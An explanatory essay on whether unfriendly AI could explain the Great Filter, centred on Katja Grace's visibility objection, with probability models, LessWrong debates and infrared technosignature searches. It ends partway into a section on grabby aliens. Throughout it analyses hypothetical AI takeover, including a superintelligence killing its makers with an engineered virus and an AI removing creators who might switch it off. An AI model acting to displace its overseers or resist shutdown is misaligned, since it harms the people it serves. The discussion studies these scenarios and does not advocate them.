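# Can unfriendly AI be the Great Filter? Katja Grace's visibility objection

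## The Great Filter and Grace's argument that an expanding AI cannot be it

The Great Filter is whatever makes it very unlikely that a given star or planet produces a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. The economist Robin Hanson named it in a 1998 essay, *The Great Filter*. The puzzle behind it is older. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues over lunch where all the aliens were, and nobody has yet found a trace of one.

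The question is pressing because of the size and age of the universe, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains in *Where Are They?* (2008). Our galaxy has around 100 billion stars, the observable universe has around 100 billion galaxies, and some planets are billions of years older than Earth. Crossing the galaxy would take little time by comparison. Probes that mine materials where they land, build copies of themselves and send them onward could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years at a tenth of the speed of light, or perhaps twenty million at a hundredth. A single civilisation that wanted to expand would be enough to fill the galaxy this way, however many others preferred to stay at home.

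So something stops nearly all of them, and where that happens matters a good deal to us. With an early filter, the main obstacle comes before the stage humanity has reached. Perhaps chemistry almost never produces anything that copies itself, or perhaps the hard part is the step from simple cells to complex ones, which took about 1.8 billion years on Earth and, as far as anyone knows, happened once. With a late filter, many planets reach our stage but almost none gets further. A diagram in *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?* shows the two as possible breaks in one chain from a lifeless planet to an explosion of colonies. Hanson concluded that the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the worse our prospects probably are.

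AI became a candidate for a late filter through the study of existential risks, which are catastrophes that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripple its future. Bostrom's essay names several, including nuclear war, an engineered superbug and superintelligent AI "with destructive goals". He doesn't say that any of these is the filter, and he argues that the filter would have to destroy virtually every advanced civilisation, because a few that escaped could go on to fill the galaxy. Asteroids don't meet that condition, but a technology that every civilisation eventually discovers and almost none survives would. Dangerous AI seems to fit fairly well, because any species that builds computers might develop it, and if giving a machine safe goals is hard, it is presumably hard for every species.

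The damage also has to last, because a collapse that sets a civilisation back a thousand years is negligible on this timescale. Hanson later went further in *Two Types of Future Filters*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, arguing that even a disaster that killed every human might only cause a delay, since Earth should stay habitable for another 1.5 billion years or so, long enough for big brains to evolve again.

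### Catastrophes that cannot be filters

Katja Grace added another requirement in *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*, a short post published on her blog, Meteuphoric, on 5 November 2010. The post identifies two kinds of existential risk that cannot account for any part of the Great Filter, however likely or deadly they may be.

Grace labels one kind of disaster "Too big": anything that would destroy everyone in the observable universe at once, or destroy space itself. Her examples are the shutdown of a simulation in which we all live, and the breakdown of a metastable vacuum (empty space might be in an unstable state and could collapse into another). If such a disaster had ended an earlier civilisation, it would also have ended us or prevented us from existing, so it can't explain why other civilisations are missing while we are still here.

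The other kind, "Not the end", includes disasters that might destroy humanity but leave space colonisation from Earth possible. AI belongs here because a superintelligent AI, Grace writes, "would presumably be better at colonizing the stars than humans are". She also lists a "transcending upload" (a human mind that runs on a computer and improves itself until it is unrecognisable), a repressive totalitarian state, and a slow erosion of whatever makes human life valuable. In each case, the loss could be enormous from our point of view while a distant astronomer still saw a civilisation spreading. The "light cone" in her title is the whole region that something leaving a planet at up to the speed of light could ever reach, and an AI that consumed this region would leave the sky far from silent.

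Bostrom's essay already contained the basis for Grace's argument. He expects self-copying, unmanned probes controlled by an artificial intelligence to do the colonising. His essay therefore treats AI both as a possible reason why nobody colonises the galaxy and as the most likely means of colonising it, but he doesn't remark on the tension.

Grace writes that humans *could* be destroyed without ruling out space colonization, and that an AI would *presumably* be good at it. She doesn't say that an AI would want to colonize space. The difference between being able to expand and choosing to is clearer in her totalitarian case, where Bostrom and Hanson disagree with her. Bostrom lists a permanent global tyranny as an existential risk and doesn't suggest that it would still allow colonization. Hanson thinks a powerful world government might forbid interstellar colonies for fear that the colonists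 would outgrow it, and so could be a filter after all. Whether a catastrophe belongs under "Not the end" therefore depends on what the survivors or successors choose to do.

Grace thought all the other risks "listed in Nick Bostrom's paper" could be filters. She most likely meant his earlier survey, *Existential Risks*, which sorts dangers by how many people they affect, how severe they are, and how likely they are.

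She also drew a practical conclusion from the self-indication assumption (SIA), which holds that a hypothesis gains probability in proportion to how many observers in our situation it implies. In March of the same year, she had used SIA to argue in *SIA doomsday* (Grace 2010) that much of the filter probably lies ahead of us. If many planets reach our stage and then fail, the universe contains many observers in our situation, so SIA favours that hypothesis. In the November post, she argues that the extra probability goes only to risks that can be filters. An AI that expands through its light cone gets none of it, so she concludes that AI is less of a concern *relative to other existential risks* than one would otherwise think. Her companion post has a stronger claim as its title, *SIA says AI is no big threat*.

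Grace does not dismiss the risk from AI altogether, because the conclusion is different under a rival rule, the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA, we should reason as if we were drawn at random from the actual observers in some chosen reference class, such as all humans who ever live. This leads to the Doomsday Argument: if a vast number of people were still to come, we would be unlikely to find ourselves among the earliest, so a short future becomes more likely. The argument applies whether a disaster leaves behind a colonising machine or only rubble. Grace accepts that it still raises the probability of AI catastrophe, and adds that the result depends entirely on the choice of reference class.

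### The premises

Some terms will keep the pieces apart. An unfriendly AI is an AI far more capable than people whose goals lead it to destroy or displace its makers. An expanding AI is one that goes on to take over matter and energy in other star systems. Our past light cone is all the places and times from which light could have reached us by now. The visibility objection then runs like this:

1. An unfriendly AI that has displaced its makers would have a fair chance of becoming an expanding AI.
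2. If many expanding AIs had arisen in our past light cone, we would see at least one of them, or one would already have overrun us.
3. We see none, and none has overrun us.
4. So unfriendly AIs of this kind are not what empties the sky.

Grace's post supplies the first premise and the conclusion. The second she leaves to the reader, and later writers spelled it out.

Grace's argument treats two situations as one, although they differ as evidence. In one, an AI that started far away has altered enough stars for telescopes to detect the change but hasn't reached us. People could be alive to see that change. Our sky looks natural, and the absence of such changes is evidence against expanding AIs nearby.

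In the other situation, the AI reached the Solar System long ago and put it to use, and nobody evolved here to ask the question. This makes the fact that we haven't been overrun much harder to interpret as evidence. Everyone who is able to ask will find that nothing has overrun them, whether expanding AIs are rare or common. Philosophers call this a selection effect, a bias in what we observe because only some situations contain observers like us. Bostrom makes the same point about the origin of life. Every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so we can't infer from our own case how often that happens. Premise 2 therefore depends mostly on our not seeing expanding AIs, and that evidence would be weaker if they travelled so fast that they arrived almost together with their own light.

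### The arithmetic

A small model shows how much premise 1 has to deliver. Suppose that N planets in our past light cone produce a civilisation at our stage. AI destroys a share d of these civilisations. Each AI that does so goes on to expand with probability a, and each civilisation that escapes this fate expands with probability s. The expected number of expanders is then

N[da + (1 − d)s]

where the first term counts the AIs and the second counts the makers who survived.

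If a and s are equal, the bracket reduces to a, the total is Na, and d drops out. The number of expanders is then the same whether AI kills every civilisation or none, which is the core of the objection.

Take N as 1,000,000 and both a and s as 0.01. If AI never destroys anyone, 10,000 civilisations expand. If it destroys nine in ten, so that d is 0.9, then 9,000 AIs expand along with 1,000 surviving civilisations, which makes 10,000 again. Nuclear war behaves differently, because a planet that has killed itself that way launches nothing. Put war in the place of AI, with a at zero, and the same 90% death rate cuts the total to 1,000. (That is still far too many for a silent sky. To bring the expected number down to three, war would have to end about 99.97% of civilisations, which is Bostrom's demand for near-universal destruction in figures.)

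If Grace is right that an AI would be the better coloniser, then a is larger than s, and unfriendly AI makes the silence harder to explain. Doubling a to 0.02, with the other figures unchanged, raises the number of expanders in the model from 10,000 to 19,000.

If each of the 900,000 AIs independently has a probability a of expanding, the chance that none expands is (1 − a) raised to the power 900,000, or very nearly e^(−900,000a). For that chance to be at least 5%, a must be below about 3 in a million. So for unfriendly AI to explain why we see no other civilisations, AIs would have to overthrow nine civilisations in ten, and then all but about three in every million of those AIs would have to avoid expanding in any way we could notice. The surviving tenth of civilisations would have to be nearly as reluctant to expand, and unfriendly AI would not explain why.

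The million planets are only an illustration, since nobody knows N, but a small N wouldn't support the AI explanation. If only ten planets ever reached our stage, the same probabilities would give an expected 0.1 expanders, and an empty sky would be unsurprising. But an early filter would then account for nearly all of the filtering, and AI wouldn't explain the empty sky, however deadly it was.

The assumption of independence is the more serious weakness. The figure of 3 in a million treats each AI's behavior as independent of the others', but all such machines may share some reason for staying put, such as a physical constraint or a goal that minds of that kind end up with. Then a is either close to zero for all of them or sizeable for all of them, and the question is how plausible the shared reason is. Someone who gives it one chance in ten is not making an arithmetic mistake, and the silent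 sky should make them somewhat more confident of it. They have in mind a quiet outcome, an AI catastrophe after which nothing visible spreads from the planet. The calculation allows for quiet outcomes only if they are close to universal.

### Who had thought otherwise?

Others were discussing the idea that week. On 29 October 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had published an attack on the "scary idea" of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, and users of the forum LessWrong were discussing his essay (2010). A post there from 1 November, *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, asked the institute to make its case properly. It also noted that the sky shows no "paper-clippers", the forum's stock example of a powerful AI with a pointless goal, and suggested that unfriendly AI might therefore not be the worst existential risk. The post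 is dated four days before Grace's, but LessWrong posts can be edited later, so the order isn't certain. Its argument is also less careful than Grace's. It assumes that life is not rare, and it treats the missing paper-clippers as evidence about AI in particular, although colonisers of every sort are missing. Hanson's *Beware Future Filters* followed on 4 November, and later writers cite it alongside Grace's post of the next day.

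In 2012 Hanson urged readers to allow for a substantial chance of a future disaster that would destroy our ability or inclination to make visible use of the resources in space. He added in parentheses that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". This is premise 2 in its plainest form, and it depends entirely on the claim that such an AI should be visible.

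Gregory Lewis read the remark and built a LessWrong post around it the same year, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI). Hanson had described the filter as standing between dead matter and "expanding, lasting life". Lewis argued that an unfriendly AI is an example of such life, so whatever makes it rare must make these AIs rare too. He included the second branch of the premise, that we might see nothing because the AIs would have wiped us out. He also claimed that belief in a late filter is in tension with belief in AI as the main existential risk. Lewis recommended Grace's earlier and deeper treatment, and was surprised to find no similar discussion on LessWrong. He put the text on his own website in January 2015 as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*.

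One of the first commenters, who wrote as an insider, objected that he had refuted a view that nobody held. The commenter said the standard view among the Singularity Institute's people had always been that unfriendly AI "exacerbates, and certainly does not explain" the puzzle of the filter, and could not recall any of them thinking otherwise. The commenter suspected that critics had noticed an argument that would make AI look more threatening, wrongly assumed that people who fear AI must endorse it, and then enjoyed refuting it.

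Others were less sure that nobody held the view Grace criticized. One commenter said many people understood the institute to be claiming that unfriendly AI is the biggest risk. That claim would have a problem, because a late filter that AI can't explain implies some unidentified danger much more likely than AI. Someone replied that this inference depends entirely on the filter being late, which is a big assumption. Another commenter agreed about the fallacy but thought a few fringe enthusiasts did argue that loosely.

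The record supports both sides to a degree. The formula gives "exacerbates" whenever a is larger than s, so the insider's view was the correct reading of the model. But Bostrom, who was not a fringe figure, listed destructive superintelligence in 2008 among the risks that might produce a filter, without warning that it differs from nuclear war in this respect.

The question seems to be settled on LessWrong. *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox*, a speculative post from May 2023, grants that unfriendly AI can't be the filter "in a normal sense" and has to invoke faster-than-light travel to get around this. Elsewhere, people kept raising the older idea as if nobody had objected. That same month, Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, raised the possibility for readers in the intelligence services, and in 2024 Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain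 the Fermi Question?* reported on a paper by Garrett that proposes AI as the filter.

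## AI disasters that would leave the sky silent

Under Premise 1, an AI that has displaced its makers has a fair chance of spreading to other stars. Writers have imagined several outcomes in which this never happens and the sky stays silent. AI-enabled weapons might kill everyone before any AI can survive on its own. A takeover might destroy the industry the AI depends on. An AI might complete its goal on its home planet and stop. Machines might never be more than tools, and stop working when their makers die out. Or they might be able to spread but prefer to hide or stay at home.

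### Two published cases for AI as the filter

Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, makes the fullest case for such a disaster in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He argues that AI can advance quickly because it improves mainly through computation, while space settlement is limited by energy, materials and the frailty of bodies. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, but a self-sustaining settlement on another planet perhaps not for centuries. Disaster would therefore strike while a civilisation still lives on one planet. If that happens everywhere, civilisations send out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years.

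He puts this lifetime into the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in our galaxy are transmitting at any one time:

N = R\* · fp · ne · fl · fi · ft · L

R\* is the rate at which stars form, fp the fraction of stars with planets, and ne the number of suitable planets in each such system. The next three terms are the fractions of those planets that go on to develop life, intelligence and advanced technology, and L is the number of years a civilisation transmits. Garrett puts the product of the first three terms at about 0.1 a year and the product of the next three at 0.1. He calls the second figure highly optimistic, since biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. N is then about 0.01 × L, or one to two civilisations in the whole Milky Way. With so few transmitting, it is not surprising that radio searches have found nothing.

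But Grace's objection concerns what extinct civilisations leave behind, and N doesn't count those. On Garrett's figures, a new technical civilisation appears about once a century, or 50 million over five billion years. If AI ended each one and outlived it, the galaxy has produced 50 million AIs. For silence to have even a 5% probability, each AI's chance of expanding would have to be below about 6 in 100 million, by the same calculation as for the million planets earlier. The biologists' values would mean far fewer AIs, but they would also mean an early filter that left little of the silence for AI to explain.

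In Garrett's account, what happens to the AI depends on the disaster. In one version, rival groups turn AI into weapons before it becomes superintelligent, its fast decisions escalate a conflict, and nuclear war ends "both artificial and biological technical civilisations". That would leave the sky silent, although the filter would be the war, which AI only triggers. In the other version, a superintelligence finds its makers a nuisance and releases an engineered virus. The virus would leave the machines running, and Garrett never explains what stops them. He remarks that a post-biological civilisation would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the Galaxy. He then treats the absence of such civilisations as further support for a filter, but his filter needs to explain that absence. He also wants humanity to settle several planets so that some survive if AI destroys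 one, but this helps only against an AI that stays on one planet.

Garrett has since offered a different explanation. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, proposes that AI speeds up technology so much that civilisations soon pass beyond anything we can detect. If technology grows exponentially at a rate α, the detectable period is

τ = (1/α) ln(Kmax/Kmin)

where Kmin and Kmax are the least and most advanced technology that our instruments can pick up. He assumes a millionfold range, whose logarithm is about 14. Technology that doubles every five years (α ≈ 0.14) is then visible for about a century, and at α = 1 the period is about 14 years. He puts τ in place of L in the Drake equation and again gets one or two civilisations. So the same sum fits a galaxy where civilisations die young and one where they are abundant, long-lived and out of sight, and radio silence can't tell us which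 we live in. The newer idea gives an expanding AI little cover, however. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, accepts that waste heat from very large structures would stay detectable whatever technology produced it, because energy is conserved.

Bailey arrives at AI by elimination. He thinks natural disasters are too rare, climate change is slow enough for a species to respond to, and nuclear weapons are hard to build and humanity has already survived decades with them. He then borrows two claims from Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so we shouldn't expect clever machines to share our values. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as surviving, gaining resources and improving one's own abilities. A machine with those goals would compete with its makers,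 and Bailey compares our prospects to those of the Neanderthals.

Unlike Garrett, Bailey suggests what might happen next. The filter may be the AI built by whichever species developed one first, "now moving through the cosmos" and extinguishing any biological rivals who reveal themselves. For our sky to look as it does, this expanding AI would have to cross the galaxy without putting much matter or energy to visible use, although Bailey has just argued that it would seek resources.

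### Why most goals lead outwards

Instrumental convergence is the main support for premise 1. An AI that wants as much of something as possible, whether paperclips or proofs, can make more of it with two stars than with one, even if its goal has nothing to do with space. The same reasoning explains why it might remove its makers, who use resources and might switch it off. In *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, a LessWrong post, the earth scientist Craig Walton therefore finds it contrived to suppose that an AI would eradicate its creators and then lose all interest in expansion.

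The argument is weaker for an AI with a modest goal. In the discussion under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, one commenter imagined an AI with orders to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It stimulates everyone's pleasure centres, works out how to blow up the Sun, and shuts down once it has met its goal. Another commenter replied that an AI that maximises its *probability* of success could never be certain it had succeeded. The device meant to destroy the Sun might have failed, or aliens might restore the Sun, so the AI should send out probes to make sure if they need few resources. On this view, the AI would keep taking resources unless its designer penalised it for doing so.

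The probes may well need little energy to launch. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (June 2026), Ivliev calculates that sending a 10-kilogram probe to another star at 1% of the speed of light would take 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about what sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of collector near Earth in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would cover the 10,000 or so target systems within 100 light-years. If each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years.

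Ivliev concludes that a backup among the stars is rational whenever

pV > c

where V is the value placed on whatever the backup protects, p is the chance per billion years that a disaster in one place destroys it, and c is the cost of the programme as a share of the energy budget. The inequality is rough. Value and cost need a common unit, and the left side should shrink to allow for backups that fail. But with c so small, almost any lasting goal passes the test. An AI that wants Earth to stay in a certain condition could lose it to an asteroid or to visitors, so it has a reason to post guards. The engineer Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, adds that anything which has to outlast its home star must eventually leave it.

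A commenter in the LessWrong discussion had pointed out that the argument for probes doesn't apply if a goal needs no further energy and has a "small, bounded success condition". The example was an AI whose goal requires humans to be present but forbids it to create any. Once the last human is dead, nothing it does can improve the result. In Ivliev's terms, p is zero because there is nothing left to lose. The same would be true of an AI that only wanted to win a particular war by a particular date. It might later doubt whether it had won, but sending probes couldn't change the outcome.

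So a quiet outcome requires the AI to have a limited goal and to achieve it in a way that nothing can later undo. People give machines many tasks of this kind, and an AI could conceivably kill its makers while pursuing one. But a civilisation that builds one powerful AI will probably build others. Either all of them would need such goals, or one that had such a goal would have to disable the rest before it stopped.

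### Broken machines, idle tools and quiet lives

An AI may also be unable to expand, even if its goals call for it. Ivliev describes a threshold called autonomous AI-cosmoindustry, at which machines can mine, manufacture, repair themselves and launch interstellar probes with little help from living beings. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from it. An AI that killed everyone well before then would depend on power stations and chip factories that still needed human workers, so it would stop running once spare parts ran out.

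One reply is that an AI clever enough to defeat its makers would foresee this and wait, so only clumsier AIs would fail this way. In the discussion under Walton's post, someone argued that a machine able to wipe out humanity in a second could surely reach the Moon more easily than we did. A commenter then described a less reliable AI, skilled enough to destroy its civilisation but still prone to hallucinations in unfamiliar situations, which later destroy the AI too. Someone replied that the range of possibilities is huge, but that alien AIs would have to destroy themselves or decide against expanding every time.

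In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) thinks intelligent species die out because they stop having enough children, which doesn't require a takeover. The world's fertility rate fell from 5.3 births per woman in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and he projects that it will settle near 1.35. In his model, the population then falls below 10,000 around the year 3000, or around 2434 if the rate settles at 0.6. He expects other species to follow the same path once they have medicine, contraception and comfortable lives.

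Dougan sees that he must then explain why their machines don't colonise the galaxy. He answers that machines never become conscious, remain tools, and stop operating when nobody needs them. His evidence is that we would otherwise see them, which is circular, because he infers this claim about machines from the same silent sky he uses it to explain. He also doesn't show that expansion requires consciousness. A probe instructed to copy itself is a tool, and it would keep doing so after everyone who could have recalled it had died.

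Other writers expect that capable machines won't want to spread. The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* (Scientific American, 2024) that natural selection made biological creatures aggressive but won't shape their electronic successors, which might lead "quiet, contemplative lives" for a billion years. In a post responding to them, Walton argues that machines which copy themselves across interstellar distances can't keep all their copies identical, since information travels no faster than light, so variants will arise and those that spread best will become common. His argument explains why expansion would be hard to stop once it had begun, but doesn't show that it would begin. Walton allows that an AI determined to avoid evolution could do so by never expanding.

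A contemplative civilisation would have to keep to its decision to stay at home for a billion years, though, while a dead planet would stay silent anyway. If the civilisation had a 1% chance of changing its mind in each million years, its chance of staying at home for the whole billion would be about 4 in 100,000.

In a May 2026 article for the Russian newspaper *Troitsky Variant*, which Ivliev summarises, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov argues that civilisations grow too complex for their members to steer and hand the large decisions to AI. In his account, a rational AI then sees no point in galactic expansion if the main motives for it are prestige and romance. This isn't an AI disaster, since nobody has to die. But the disaster accounts leave surviving civilisations free to expand, and Popov's account explains why they might not, because their AI would dissuade them.

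Ivliev accepts that AI might end projects undertaken for glory, but he rejects the idea that every civilisation would stay at home. Rational behaviour depends on goals, and an AI that cares about survival or knowledge has good reason to make backups. A single exception of this kind would be enough to disprove the idea. He expects such expansion to be slow, sparse and hard to see, but thinks it would probably still have left something in or near the Solar System. He takes the fact that nothing has been found as a sign that no old civilisation within reach of us passed his threshold. That evidence is thin for now, since he also says that searches for alien artefacts remain underdeveloped.

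Fear is another possible reason to keep quiet. A commenter in the 2012 LessWrong discussion modelled it as a game with 100 players in separate rooms, one of whom is stronger than the rest but doesn't know it. If the strong player expands, they get a large prize and the others get nothing. If the strong player hides, everyone who hid gets a small prize and everyone who expanded gets nothing. When all the others hide, a player who expands has a 1% chance of the large prize, so hiding is better only if the small prize is worth more than a hundredth of the large one. When all the others expand, expanding is always better. Universal hiding can therefore be stable, but the prizes here are something like one star and a whole galaxy, so players would have to value survival far above growth. Ellery points out that frightened civilisations would also want to know who else is out there, and that self-replicating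 probes are the most efficient way to explore quietly.

### The need for a common cause

Each of these outcomes could happen somewhere, but quiet outcomes explain the silent sky only if they happen almost everywhere. Suppose each civilisation independently has a 0.27 probability of ending quietly. The probability that ten civilisations all do so is 0.27¹⁰, or about 2 in a million, and Garrett's figures imply 50 million civilisations.

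Now suppose there is a 1% chance that some common cause makes every case quiet, and that otherwise the cases are independent as before. The probability of silence from n civilisations is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.27ⁿ

The second term approaches zero as n grows, but the total never falls below 1%. With only ten civilisations, the common cause accounts for more than 99.9% of the probability of silence. Anyone who explains the empty sky by quiet AI is therefore relying, at least implicitly, on a common cause.

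Uncertainty about how often AI disasters are quiet is not enough to explain a silent sky. Suppose the rate is the same for every civilisation but is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The probability that n civilisations are all quiet is then 1/(n + 1), which is about 9% for ten civilisations but only about 1 in 50 million for 50 million. To explain silence on that scale, there must be a non-negligible chance that the rate is 100%, or so close that the difference doesn't matter.

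The sky could also be silent because civilisations hardly ever arise. If that possibility has a 30% chance and a common cause has 1% of the remaining 70%, rarity starts out about 43 times as likely as a common cause. Both predict silence, so observing a silent sky doesn't change that ratio. The silence almost rules out a galaxy full of independent AIs, but it doesn't favour quiet AI over an early filter.

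Some of the mechanisms are unlikely to be common to many civilizations. Whether AI-enabled weapons lead to war depends on a planet's politics, and a LessWrong commenter noted that some aliens, such as insect-like ones, might be much better than we are at solving coordination problems. Whether an AI's goal has a final success condition depends on what its builders happened to ask for. If the orthogonality thesis is right, intelligence alone won't lead all those AIs to the same kind of goal.

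Popov's mechanism is a stronger candidate, because reasoning might lead all sufficiently rational minds to the same conclusion, though Ivliev's point about differing goals counts against it. A physical limit would be stronger still. Another commenter in the same discussion suggested that the smallest set of machines able to sustain an industry might be too large to fit into any starship. That limit would hold on every planet, but it would stop the AI's makers as well as the AI, so the filter would be the difficulty of star travel rather than AI. One old civilisation that suppressed all the others could also be a common cause, which is close to what Bailey imagines, but that civilisation would have had to expand first.

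Garrett's race between technologies comes closest to a common cause in which AI does the damage. Perhaps AI always becomes able to destroy a civilisation well before machines can survive without one, because building minds is easier than building a self-sufficient industry. Every planet would then pass through a dangerous gap in which an AI disaster would leave no surviving machines to expand into space. To explain a silent sky, almost no civilisation could survive this gap. If the gap lasts a century and every civilisation that survives it expands, the risk of destruction on every planet would have to be about 15% in each year of that century to give even a 5% chance that all 50 million of Garrett's civilisations stay quiet.

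## Whether we would see an expanding AI: speed, selection and grabby aliens

Premise 2 was that we would notice if many AIs had outlived their makers and spread. Whether we would see such an AI depends on how brightly its machinery glows and how fast it travels.

### What astronomers have searched

Any machine that uses energy gives it off as heat, so astronomers search for large-scale engineering by looking for heat. The usual target is a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that orbits a star and captures some of its light. The star would look too dim in visible light and too bright in the infrared, whether the swarm belonged to an AI or its makers. A civilisation that runs on the light of a whole galaxy is "Type III" on a scale that the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964.

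In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015), Griffith and colleagues searched about 100,000 galaxies in images from the infrared satellite WISE. They found none with more than 85% of its starlight turned into waste heat, and expected to lower that limit to 50% after checking 50 unusual galaxies more carefully. In *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016), Lacki looked for a more extreme case, in which a galaxy is hidden behind an opaque screen barely warmer than empty space. Such a galaxy would stand out in the Planck satellite's microwave maps, but Lacki found none among roughly three million galaxies.

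When a search of n galaxies finds nothing, the true share of galaxies of the kind sought is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. On Griffith's numbers, this means that fewer than about 1 galaxy in 33,000 has nearly all its starlight captured, and on Lacki's, that fewer than about 1 in a million is cold and completely hidden. But dust, young stars and the surroundings of black holes also glow in the infrared, so neither search could have picked out an AI that captured a tenth of a galaxy's light.

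Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, studied fewer galaxies to gain sensitivity. They modelled the stars, dust and black holes of 129 nearby galaxies from measurements at 24 wavelengths. A swarm would both dim the starlight and add heat, while the heat from ordinary dust should match the amount predicted from the starlight. They tested the method by adding artificial swarms to the data, and could detect one that captured only 4–5% of the starlight in a galaxy that forms few new stars. None of the 129 real galaxies showed a swarm, but the sample is so small that up to 2.6% of galaxies could still have swarms that capture a quarter of their light.

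Curtis and colleagues also discuss a 2026 survey of about 20,000 galaxies by Huang and colleagues. The survey put waste heat below 1.7–2.9% of a typical galaxy's starlight. It left out galaxies with the infrared colours of heavy star formation or an active black hole, but a galaxy with a Type III civilisation could have those colours too.

A project called Hephaistos examined about 5 million stars within 1,000 light years and in 2024 identified seven small red stars with unexplained infrared light. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the stars were ordinary, with no sign of the youth that would explain a dusty disc. The James Webb Space Telescope observed two of them in 2025. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in a later paper of *Project Hephaistos*, report that the extra light comes from dusty galaxies far behind the stars. WISE's images were too blurry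 to separate the galaxies from the stars. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) reports that three more candidates have radio sources close by, which also suggests background galaxies. Zackrisson and colleagues think such galaxies could well explain all seven candidates, including the remaining two.

An AI could escape all these searches if it used little energy or chose its stars carefully. Lacki's later paper, *Sunscreen* (2018), deals with galaxies in which swarms cover only some of the stars. Most of a galaxy's light comes from its few brightest stars, but dim stars are far more numerous and last far longer, so a patient AI might prefer them and leave the galaxy almost as bright as before. Ivliev points out that finding no waste heat doesn't rule out his thin network of machine outposts.

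How likely an AI is to leave 95% of the starlight unused depends on why it expanded. An AI that wants as much of something as possible has no obvious reason to do so, while one that only wants backups has no reason to take more than it needs. The searches are therefore strong evidence against the first kind and almost none against the second.

### The speed objection

A commenter under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* pointed out that the selection effect described earlier would hide nearly all such civilisations if they spread at almost the speed of light, because their machines would arrive just after the light that revealed them.

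Suppose an expansion starts at distance D and moves at speed v. Its light reaches us after a time D/c, where c is the speed of light, and its machines arrive after D/v. We can see it coming for

D(1/v − 1/c)

From a billion light years away, that is a billion years at half the speed of light but only about 10 million at 0.99c.

The same reasoning gives the share of expansions that we could see before they reached us. Imagine a universe that doesn't itself expand, in which AIs set out at a constant rate everywhere. Of those that set out a time t ago, we can see the ones within a distance ct, and those within vt have already arrived. Volume grows as the cube of distance, so the share that we can see but that hasn't arrived is

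1 − (v/c)³

whatever t is. The last column of this table supposes that we would expect ten expansions in our past light cone, and gives the chance of seeing none of them when none has reached us.

| Speed | Warning from 1 billion light years | Share visible but not yet here | Chance of an empty sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 9 billion years | 99.9% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.5c | 1 billion years | 87.5% | 1 in 6,300 |
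| 0.9c | 110 million years | 27% | 7% |
| 0.99c | 10 million years | 3% | 74% |

These figures are only an illustration, because the real universe is expanding and early arrivals would stop later ones from starting. But they show that the objection is sound for very fast expansion and weak for anything slower. The more AIs there are, the faster they must expand for the objection to hold. If we expected a thousand expansions, about 30 would be visible even at 0.99c.

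Other commenters doubted that a probe could survive the journey, since dust would pulverise it at that speed. The commenter who had raised the objection replied that particle accelerators already reach far more extreme speeds, and that the hard part was stopping at the other end without being destroyed. Nobody in the thread offered a convincing way to do that.

### Why our date matters

The best reply in the thread accepted the speed and argued from timing. If fast expanders were common, they would have filled most of the universe long ago. Nearly all civilisations that saw an empty sky would then have done so early, before the machines arrived, and very few would still be appearing as late as we did.

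The same static universe shows how strong this effect can be. Let X be the expected number of expansions to have reached a given place by a given time. The share of places still free is e^(−X), and X grows as the fourth power of time, because older expansions have covered more space and more of them have started. If X is 10 today, only one place in 22,000 is still free. At half the universe's present age, X was about 0.6 and more than half of all places were free. If new civilisations arise at a steady rate wherever there is room, about 12,000 times as many would have appeared per million years then as now. Our late date would therefore be evidence against common, fast expanders even if we could learn nothing from the sky.

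Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, makes a fuller calculation that allows for the expansion of the universe. Kipping assumes that self-copying machines are launched at a constant rate per galaxy, starting when the universe was 4.5 billion years old. At 0.1c, the machines would have filled half the universe by now if about one galaxy in a million had ever launched them. Close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. A tenfold increase in the launch rate takes the universe from half full to 99.9% full, so only a narrow range of rates would make expanders common and still leave much of space empty.

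Kipping's argument from our date requires only that the machines prevent observers like us from arising in the regions they fill. It therefore applies whether or not anyone could see the AI, provided the AI uses up habitable planets or guards them. It doesn't apply to an AI that leaves a small backup on an asteroid and lets life on the local planets evolve undisturbed.

### The grabby aliens model

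The reply about our date assumed that civilisations appear at a steady rate. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, instead assume that the rate climbs steeply with time, which makes it puzzling that we appeared so early.

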